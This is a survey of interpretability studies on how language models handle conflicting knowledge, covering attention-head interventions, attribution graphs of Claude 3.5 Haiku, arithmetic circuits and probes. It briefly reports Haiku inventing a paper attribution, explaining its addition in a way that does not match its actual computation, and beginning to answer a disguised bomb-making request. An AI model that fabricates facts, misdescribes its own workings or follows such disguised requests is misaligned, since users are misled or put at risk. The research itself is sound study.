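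They also built a miniature transformer on paper to show how one head can do both jobs. It has two layers with one head each, and it must recall stored facts about subjects and copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The head in the first layer labels each word with the word before it. The head in the second layer uses those labels to find the word to copy, but it also attends to subjects and produces the facts stored about them. If a prompt calls for both, the model gives the memorised answer when

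*e*^*C*₁ × *C*₃ < *e*^*C*₂ × *C*₄

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the second-layer head attends to the copyable word and to the subject, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it writes the corresponding answers.

If copying dominates, ablating either head weakens the copied answer, so a researcher might label both as context heads. But removing only the first-layer head leaves the other able only to recall facts, because it can no longer find the word to copy. Removing both destroys the memorised answer as well as the copied one. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a dual-purpose head in a simplified setting. Their proof shows that such heads are possible, but not how common they are in real models, which have hundreds of heads.

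### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed an intervention called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to avoid these interactions. To favour the memorised answer, it works as follows:

1. Using four example questions, scale each head up or down on its own and record the change in the probability of the memorised answer.
2. Discard any head that makes this answer less likely under any type of conflict. From the rest, keep the five or ten with the largest overall benefit, noting which to strengthen and which to weaken.
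3. Run the model normally on a new prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
4. Run it again on the same prompt. This time, add a multiple of each saved output to the head's current output, positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken.

The saved outputs come from a run without interventions, so altering an early head can't change the correction applied to a later head. To favour the context instead of the model's memory, the researcher selects heads that make the context's answer more likely.

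The next table shows Gemma-2b's accuracy, averaged over six sets of factual questions.

| | No false statement | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to ignore the context | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE with two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

For Llama2-7B, accuracy after the false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 83%. The method could also make the models favour the context, on tasks such as finishing a proverb with a specified wrong word. Across five such datasets, Gemma's average score rose from 45% to 66% and Llama2-7B's from 35% to 67%.

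Li and colleagues selected the heads using only questions about capitals, but these heads also worked well for athletes, authors and companies, unlike the single head in Pythia-1.4b. Choosing heads that help under every type of conflict may favour heads that control copying in general over heads tied to one kind of fact.

These results are good evidence that a false paragraph leaves the memorised fact in place, even when the model almost never gives it. Four examples and a handful of multipliers can't supply hundreds of different correct answers, so those answers must come from the weights. The recovered accuracy also follows what the model originally knew. Gemma named 94% of capitals and 47% of company founders correctly without any false statement, and 93% and 43% with the false paragraph and JuICE.

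### Rival facts within the weights

In all these experiments, one of the answers appears in the prompt. Pham and colleagues' invented biographies allow a test where both answers come from parametric memory. In the first version of their study, from January 2026, they prompted GPT-2 XL with the text that a person's two biographies share, stopping just before they diverge. One prompt describes a man called Niels Cavalli and ends with "University of". His two biographies continue with "Ukopnwm" and "Ohfgrgr".

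They found that attention and MLPs changed the probability of the two names most between layers 21 and 47 of the model's 48, and that attention had more effect than the MLPs throughout. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with activity recorded on another. For Cavalli, the replacement would come from a prompt about someone with a single, consistent biography who attended Ukopnwm. If attention in the patched layer settles the conflict, the model should answer "Ukopnwm".

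Patching one layer typically made the chosen fact the model's top answer in only 10–20% of university cases and 5–15% of employer cases where it had not been before. Even at layer 43, one of the most influential layers, most patches changed the probabilities by less than 7.5 percentage points, and some made the patched-in name less likely.

The replacement activity came from a prompt about someone else, so it may have carried irrelevant information. Pham and colleagues then took activity for the same person from the control model, which had not been exposed to the contradiction. This raised the best success rate for employers from 17% to 27% (at layer 44), but universities showed little improvement. Patching worked far better in Qwen3-4B, a newer model, where up to 70% of attempts succeeded.

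A later version of the paper measures the gap between the probabilities of the two facts. This gap averaged almost zero before patching. Patching in either fact raised its probability relative to the other's, most strongly at layers 43 and 44 of GPT-2 XL, so both facts affect the answer at the same depth. Pham and colleagues also patched individual heads and found that a small group had most of the influence. The success rate rose steeply until they had patched about 2% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, or about 5% in GPT-2 XL, and then began to level off.

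Neither result shows where the model stores the facts. Late attention heads bring information to the last token that may come from MLPs in much earlier layers. Patching late layers can also have larger effects because fewer parts remain to counteract the change. And patching a whole layer's attention can't show whether different heads carry "Ukopnwm" and "Ohfgrgr", which would be more relevant to the question of divided belief.

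### Causal influence and separate beliefs

These interventions show that particular heads influence the answer for a given model and type of prompt, but they don't establish that the model has separate stores of belief. GPT-2's behaviour on the iPhone prompts could come from one stored fact, some heads that repeat earlier text, and others that suppress that repetition. None of these parts needs to contain a belief that Google developed the iPhone. Training on the invented biographies does put two incompatible facts into the weights, but the patches haven't separated them.

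None of these studies checked whether an intervention also changed the model's answers about the consequences of a fact, as it should if the altered part held a unified belief. One such test would be to reverse the head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b and then ask the model where the Polish parliament meets.

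## Traced computations that use several routes to a single answer

Altering an attention head can show that it affects the answer, but not the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) presents a method that Anthropic researchers developed for tracing those steps on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. For almost every prompt they investigated, the researchers found several routes to the answer, some of which cooperated while others competed.

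### How researchers build an attribution graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often has to help represent several. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using a much larger set of units, called features. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. Training penalised feature activity as well as errors, so on average only 235 are active at each token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might raise the scores of words that name a capital.

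An attribution graph is a map of which features influenced which others on the way to one particular answer. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the active features, where each attention head looks, and how much layer normalisation rescales the residual stream.
2. Build a substitute network for this prompt, with features in place of the MLPs and with attention and rescaling fixed at their recorded values. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the MLPs' output.
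3. Calculate the direct influence of each feature on every later feature and on the answer.
4. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the answer, then group related features by hand.
5. Suppress some of the remaining features in the original model, and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

In step 3, the influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

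*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is how active *s* is, and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between the two features on this prompt. Because attention and rescaling stay fixed, the influences on a feature sum exactly to its total input.

The error terms guarantee that the substitute gives the same output as the model on that prompt, so the match doesn't show whether the two networks work the same way. Most of the evidence comes from the interventions in step 5.

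### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph shows one pathway that estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature that favours answers near 92. Another pathway uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature specific to that pair, which favours answers ending in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe a third pathway of intermediate precision.

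Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit pathway.

The network needs intermediate features, such as the one for 6 and 9, because no single feature that receives a separate contribution from each number can detect a total of 5. Such a feature's inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of sums use the same numbers in the same positions. If the feature is active on both sums that equal 5, it must therefore also be active on at least one of the other two.

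The two pathways can't represent rival beliefs about the sum, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" are both true of 95 and neither is a complete answer. They divide the work. (Haiku's own explanation, that it carried the one, matches neither pathway.)

Haiku also uses parts of these pathways for other tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a list of academic references, although nothing in the list looked like a sum. The feature helped to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

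### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows two routes to that answer. In one, the model identifies the state and then its capital. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The other route is a memorised link between the two cities, through which features for Dallas raise that score directly.

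To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The direct connections from Dallas presumably still favoured Austin, so the swap probably turned two cooperating routes into competing ones, and the two-step route had more influence. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the result doesn't show how much each route normally contributes.

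The swap resembles the test for a unified belief, since changing one internal state produced the right change in an answer that depends on it. A fuller test would check other consequences, such as the time zone in Dallas. The shortcut is a reason to expect some edits to fail such tests, since an edit that gave Texas a new capital might leave the direct link from Dallas to Austin intact.

Competing pathways can also fit a single coherent view. Haiku was given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and weaker support for disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the suggestion to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. The pathways favour different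 answers, but a competent doctor would also keep a second diagnosis in mind. The graph of one prompt doesn't show whether the model is reasonably uncertain or has two conflicting beliefs.

### Familiar names and invented answers

When Haiku completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of an athlete with that name. In the graph for the chat, features related to sport raise the scores of sport names, but another pathway raises the score of an apology by more.

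The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format itself activates them, so Haiku declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and most successful interventions needed activations far above normal levels. The features they identified are probably only part of the mechanism.

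The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently inhibited the default refusal even though Haiku could not correctly name a paper.

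The pathways here compete, but not over the facts. Haiku's sport features produce a plausible guess about Batkin, which is hardly a belief that he plays pickleball. The more interesting division is between the features that determine whether Haiku claims to know something and what it actually knows. In a model with unified beliefs, these should match, but the Karpathy example suggests that in Haiku they can differ.

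Lindsey and colleagues also found a conflict over what to do rather than what is true. When a disguised request led Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb, the model had separate pathways for complying and refusing.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does.

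The traces miss part of the model's computation, and no single figure measures how much. The features built for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so they missed roughly a fifth of the MLP activity they were trained to copy. Pruning a graph typically removes about nine-tenths of its features and another fifth of the behaviour explained. In one graph, before pruning, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. In the graph for a prompt that hid a request for malware behind scrambled spelling, almost everything at the scrambled words was error terms.

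Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether changing the substitute had the same effect as changing the real model. One layer later, the effects had broadly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The discrepancies grew over further layers, so long chains of steps are less certain than short ones.

The graphs show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to those tokens, which is their most serious omission for studying knowledge conflicts. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option. In the iPhone prompts, too, the answer depended heavily on how strongly certain heads attended to "Google". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to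 the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. The researchers found the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt only because they compared it with the Batkin prompt. If something suppresses a pathway early on, a single graph may not show that there was a conflict.

### Many rules or one adding mechanism

Arithmetic suits this research because each problem has a known answer and researchers can test every combination of inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four open models. They first found a circuit by activation patching, replacing some of the model's activity with activity from other arithmetic problems. In Llama3-8B, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance when they replaced all activity outside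 it with average values. Performance here is the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, measured only on prompts that the model answered correctly.

About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers did most of the circuit's computation. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to results with a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules like these, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". Each rule raises the right answer's score slightly, and together they raise it enough to make it the top answer.

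Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still got many of these sums right because other rules also supported the answer. The rules therefore combine to produce the answer, with some redundancy.

This account also explains some of Llama3-8B's mistakes. Sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than those it got right, but the rules added less in total to the correct answer's logit. Errors seem to arise when the rules support the correct answer too weakly, rather than when the model has no relevant rule.

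Two studies from 2026 suggest a less fragmented picture. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely by format, with Llama-3-8B solving 97% of the multiplications as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. To test whether each format uses its own circuit, the researchers identified the most important neurons for each format separately, and found a shared group in every model. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the performance, and removing them destroyed it.

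The researchers then took calculations that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but got wrong when written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the errors.

| Operation | Failures repaired with activity from word problems | Failures repaired with activity from code | Shared neurons that follow exactly the same types of rule in all three formats |
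|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | over 97% | 54% |
| Subtraction | over 97% | over 97% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% | 20% |
| Division | about 90% | varies | 25% |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one circuit, rather than from different circuits. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the copied activity came from the later layers at the last token, where a probe can already read the answer. The intervention may largely have copied over a finished answer. It shows that the formats use compatible signals near the output, but the failed runs could still have diverged earlier, in the attention heads and layers that the study did not intervene on.

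Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identify a more specific shared mechanism. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it represents months in a circle of twelve and could have counted around it. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

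To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's activity from "6+8=" into unrelated month questions, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a month question into an ordinary sum produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers in the sum, so the model had not yet converted the totals to months.

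These neurons represent a total *n* as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with period *T*, the total sits at the angle

θ = 2π*n* / *T*

On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 are at the same point. On the circle with period 20, they are on opposite sides, so the two circles together distinguish them. The 28 neurons divide into clusters that each handle one period, so the apparently single mechanism is also a set of parts that work together. The short periods supply details such as the last digit, much as one pathway does in Haiku.

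The findings of Nikankin and colleagues ("bag of heuristics") and Feucht and colleagues ("one mechanism") are easier to reconcile than those labels suggest. A neuron in the cluster for period 5 could, when examined alone, seem to implement a rule about remainders. The studies also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and half the model's layers, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation. Feucht and colleagues explain one operation at the point where the model combines the two numbers.

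A shared adding mechanism is evidence for some internal unity, because changing one state has predictable effects on answers about months, weekdays and plain numbers. But a model could use the same procedure for all of these and still have conflicting beliefs, just as two people who disagree could use the same calculator.

Llama-3.1-8B can also do the addition correctly and still give the wrong month. It got "Twenty months after October" wrong, for example. When the researchers copied activity from questions like this into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct total (30 for the October question) 63% of the time. The model seems to add correctly and then fail to convert the total to a month. This kind of error doesn't require a second route to outweigh the right answer, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence of competition between routes.

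### When unreliable parts outweigh a reliable one

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a clearer case of disagreement in a very simple task. They gave seven models of up to seven billion parameters unfinished lines of Python, such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing brackets. The prompts needed one to four brackets, and the models treat each closing sequence as a single token. Every model was perfect with one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and all the GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

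Rai and colleagues then measured how often each attention head's and MLP neuron's direct contribution to the logits favoured the right number of brackets over the three alternatives. A head or neuron that always favours four brackets would score 100% on prompts that need four without tracking anything. They therefore called a head or neuron sound only if it was at least 70% accurate for more than one bracket count.

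In CodeLlama-7b, a model trained for programming, only 27 of the 1,024 heads passed the 70% accuracy threshold for exactly one count, and six passed it for two. One head in layer 30 was almost 100% accurate for all four counts. The full model averaged 96%, slightly below that head, because other parts sometimes added more to a wrong answer.

To correct this, they ranked the parts by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In the invented example of Warsaw and London, multiplying the memory pathway's output by 1.2 would make Warsaw the top answer, with 5.8 against London's 5.7. The method raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. It also improved Pythia-6.9b's arithmetic by up to about 20%.

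The idea that a sound mechanism only needs strengthening fits CodeLlama better than GPT-2 Small, the smallest model. In that model, only one head and no neurons were accurate for two bracket counts, and no head or neuron was accurate for three. All the prompts followed one template, so even CodeLlama's best head may be less general than it seems.

The unreliable parts don't look much like beliefs either. One CodeLlama neuron raises the scores of both three and four brackets when four are needed. A neuron's activity can only strengthen, weaken or reverse its output along a fixed direction, so this neuron can't raise the score of four brackets without also raising the score of three. Raising the wrong answer's score is a side effect of raising the right one's.

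The syllogism about apples and institutions, which Queloz and Beckmann discuss, comes closer to a conflict of beliefs. The formal circuit tracks whether the conclusion follows, but it is outweighed by mechanisms that use what the model has learned about the world to track whether the conclusion is plausible. An absurd conclusion is usually a good reason to distrust an argument, and it leads to a mistake here only because the task is to judge validity. Someone with consistent beliefs could accept that a conclusion follows and still find it implausible, so the model's error may lie in which of these two judgments determines its answer.

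## The same fact asked in different ways

If a model has a unified belief that bananas are yellow, it should answer "yellow" when asked their colour, agree with the statement that bananas are yellow, and use that fact to answer questions that depend on it. Researchers have compared models' responses across tasks like these, and have compared a model's answer to a question with what a probe decodes from its activations about the same question. Mismatches are common, but not all of them mean that the model has two beliefs.

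### Checking the colour of a banana

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answered yes, and it answered no when they replaced "yellow" with "red". Some of the model's attention heads respond directly to a match between the colour and the fruit, and others respond to a mismatch. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

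An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score and attends most to the positions that score highest. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions. In this case they are the colour word, where the head is looking from, and "banana", where it might look. Each stream is roughly a sum of features, so the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ × *m*ᵢⱼ

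Here *a*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is at the colour word, *b*ⱼ is how active feature *j* is at "banana", and *m*ᵢⱼ, which is set by the head's weights, measures how strongly that pair of features attracts the head's attention.

Kamath and colleagues describe "concordance heads", attention heads in which pairing yellow features with banana features raises the attention score and pairing red features with banana features lowers it. "Discordance heads" do the reverse. When the question contains "yellow", the concordance heads attend to "banana" and activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads the model to answer "Yes". When it contains "red", the discordance heads attend to "banana" and activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads it to answer "No".

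To test this account, the researchers ran the yellow prompt and changed only what these heads received from the colour word, weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended to it more, and the model's answer changed to no. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer.

Changing Haiku's answer from no to yes through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing it from yes to no through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads check different aspects of a claim and must all find a match, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the number is far too big. But the asymmetry would also appear if Haiku tended to answer "no" to questions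 in this format.

The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku answers yes to "18+5=23?" and no to "18+6=23?" At "23", a feature for numbers spaced 5 apart is active. It raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score when paired with "5", and does the opposite when paired with "6". The model can therefore judge the equation by recognising a sequence that goes up in fives, and the researchers again saw no clear sign that it calculated the sum first.

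These results come from a few prompts on one model, and Kamath and colleagues describe their conclusion as preliminary. (Joshua Batson, a co-author, has drawn a wider lesson from them, discussed later under belief.) The study found that checking a fact can work differently from producing it, but did not find that the two give conflicting answers. It did not trace how Haiku names the colour of a banana, so naming the colour and checking it may both use the same banana features. If they do, altering those features should change both answers, as a unified belief requires.

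### Correct sums and missed errors

In smaller models, producing an answer and checking one do give conflicting results. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters could judge the validity of worked solutions to short word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Some solutions had an error in the equation, some had one in the final answer, and some had the same error in both ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). A model scored a point only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version.

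| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

All four models got every sum right when they completed the equation themselves, but three of them scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on the repeated errors. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, strongly tended to call solutions with these errors valid.

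Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgments to "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers. These heads attend strongly when the digits in the equation match those in the final answer, so they detect a mismatch between the two but miss an error that appears in both. To confirm that the heads matter, the researchers gave the models solutions with the same error in both places and replaced a few heads' attention patterns with scaled-up patterns from prompts where only the equation was wrong. The models then caught many more of the errors.

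The models compute the correct sum while reading these solutions, but mostly in layers too late to use it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, probes could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads. Phi-3-Mini, which caught more repeated errors than the other models, was the only one where probes had significant success in the middle layers. Adding Qwen's residual stream from layer 22 back in at layer 1, one digit later, raised its accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

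The models' answers don't meet the working definition of a unified belief, since the same model completes "5 + 8 =" with 13 and approves a solution that gives 16. The model doesn't need a stored belief that the sum is 16 to do this, because its check tests only whether the text is consistent and runs before the model has computed the sum. A model that can write out its own working might avoid the problem, because the correct sum would then be in its context when it judges the solution. The experiment did not let the models do this, and it covered only additions of two single-digit numbers.

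### Explaining and doing

Claude's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 is the school method of carrying the one, but the traced computation works differently. Queloz and Beckmann take this as a sign that doing a task and explaining it can depend on separate circuits. They argue that when people explain how they do a task, the principles they cite normally guide their performance too.

Claude's explanation describes a sound way to add that gives the same total, so the mismatch isn't a disagreement about arithmetic. The explanation is false only as an account of what happened inside the model. Claude has presumably read many descriptions of carrying the one but no descriptions of its own internal pathways. People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, and we don't usually doubt that they had a view on the matter.

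*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that is harder to reconcile with unified beliefs. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it ended the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

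Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write examples that met given constraints, and edit others.

A model might fail these tasks because it consistently misunderstands a concept, or because it has conflicting notions of it. To tell these apart, the researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the text was a true example. The table gives results for five of the models. The paper doubles its error rates on the yes-or-no tasks so that guessing scores 1. The table undoes the doubling and shows the rates as percentages, so guessing would score 50%.

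| Model | Wrong when classifying examples | Wrong when writing examples | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 2% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This conclusion fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than those for DeepSeek-R1, which misapplied concepts about as often as the others but almost never gave inconsistent answers. R1's mistakes look more like those of a system with one consistent, partly wrong understanding. The self-check may also have been easier than applying the concepts in the other tests, since models could choose simple examples.

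The paper also reports much higher failure rates on a second, automated measure, but these are harder to interpret. Each model made up a question, answered it, wrote a slightly wrong answer on purpose, and then graded both answers. A model that approved everything would do no better than chance, so a high failure rate may reflect lenient grading as much as confusion about the concept.

The researchers based their claim that people don't fail in this way on their reading of the examples and didn't test human participants. Someone can know what a sonnet is and still write a bad one. The rhyme case is odder, because GPT-4o recognised the faulty rhyme immediately. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the relevant circuitry might have been missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed when the model wrote the line, and that we can't tell which from the answers alone.

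Models can also be better at producing something than at recognising it. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) reports that language models that write rhymed poetry well are poor at finding the rhymes in existing poems. They often miss pairs with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and group words like "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which all end in "e" but don't rhyme. Recognising rhymes and producing them seem to be partly separate skills.

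### Failing to combine two known facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether newer models use what they know when a question depends on it. They wrote 2,925 short biographies that broadly fit two similar scientists, and ended each with a fact that ruled one of them out. In their illustrative example, a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, so the answer must be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein. The models saw only the two names and the biography, and could not search the web.

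Each biography came with two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. At a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76.34% of the biographies, but still chose the wrong scientist for 18.99% of those biographies. These wrong choices made up about 61% of all its errors.

| Model and setting | Both facts correct when asked separately | Wrong scientist despite both facts |
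|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 76% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 86% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 87% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 60% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 97% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 98% | 3% |

Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models'. A model can also get a separate question right by luck, so some of these errors may come from facts it hadn't learned.

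When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude's overall error rate at the low setting fell from 24% to 0.2%. Claude could therefore make the comparison when given the facts. Its usual problem was failing to retrieve or apply a fact while choosing between two names. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, perhaps because they could write down the deciding fact before choosing.

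Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between two inference paths, in which associations common in the training data outweigh the path that uses the deciding fact. Their data rule out the simplest version of this idea, that models prefer the more famous name. Claude at the low setting made errors on 17% of questions where the wrong scientist was more famous and on 34% of the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations are more specific, linking a person to a particular award, institution or field, but they did not measure these links, and they describe their evidence as behavioural rather than mechanistic.

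A single belief that a model doesn't always use would explain the results equally well. People often fail to apply what they know. For example, someone might set off for a shop on a public holiday despite knowing that it will be closed. Failing to use a belief in this way is still a failure of unity under the working definition, but it doesn't involve a second state that favours a false answer to the separate factual questions.

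The same study included 500 everyday choices where an obvious shortcut defeats the purpose, such as walking to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away. Claude chose wrongly on 16% of them, GPT on 9%, Gemini on 4% and DeepSeek on 36%. The researchers did not separately check whether the models knew the relevant constraints, such as that a car has to be present to be washed, so these errors are weaker evidence that the models failed to use knowledge they had.

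### Facts that a probe can read but the model doesn't state

Asking a question in several ways measures only the model's answers. Researchers have also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and compared the probes' classifications with the model's answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 report by Liu and colleagues that the two do not always agree, and sets out to measure how much more a model encodes than it expresses.

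They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it had not come up. They then scored every answer using the probability that the model would write it, the probability that the model would call it "True" when asked, and the output of a probe trained on other questions. For each scoring method, they measured knowledge of a fact as

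*K* = (pairs where the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
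| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", and it never wrote the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge "Volvo Buses", it gave the answer a very high probability of being true, but it gave the incorrect answer "BMW Group" the same probability. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

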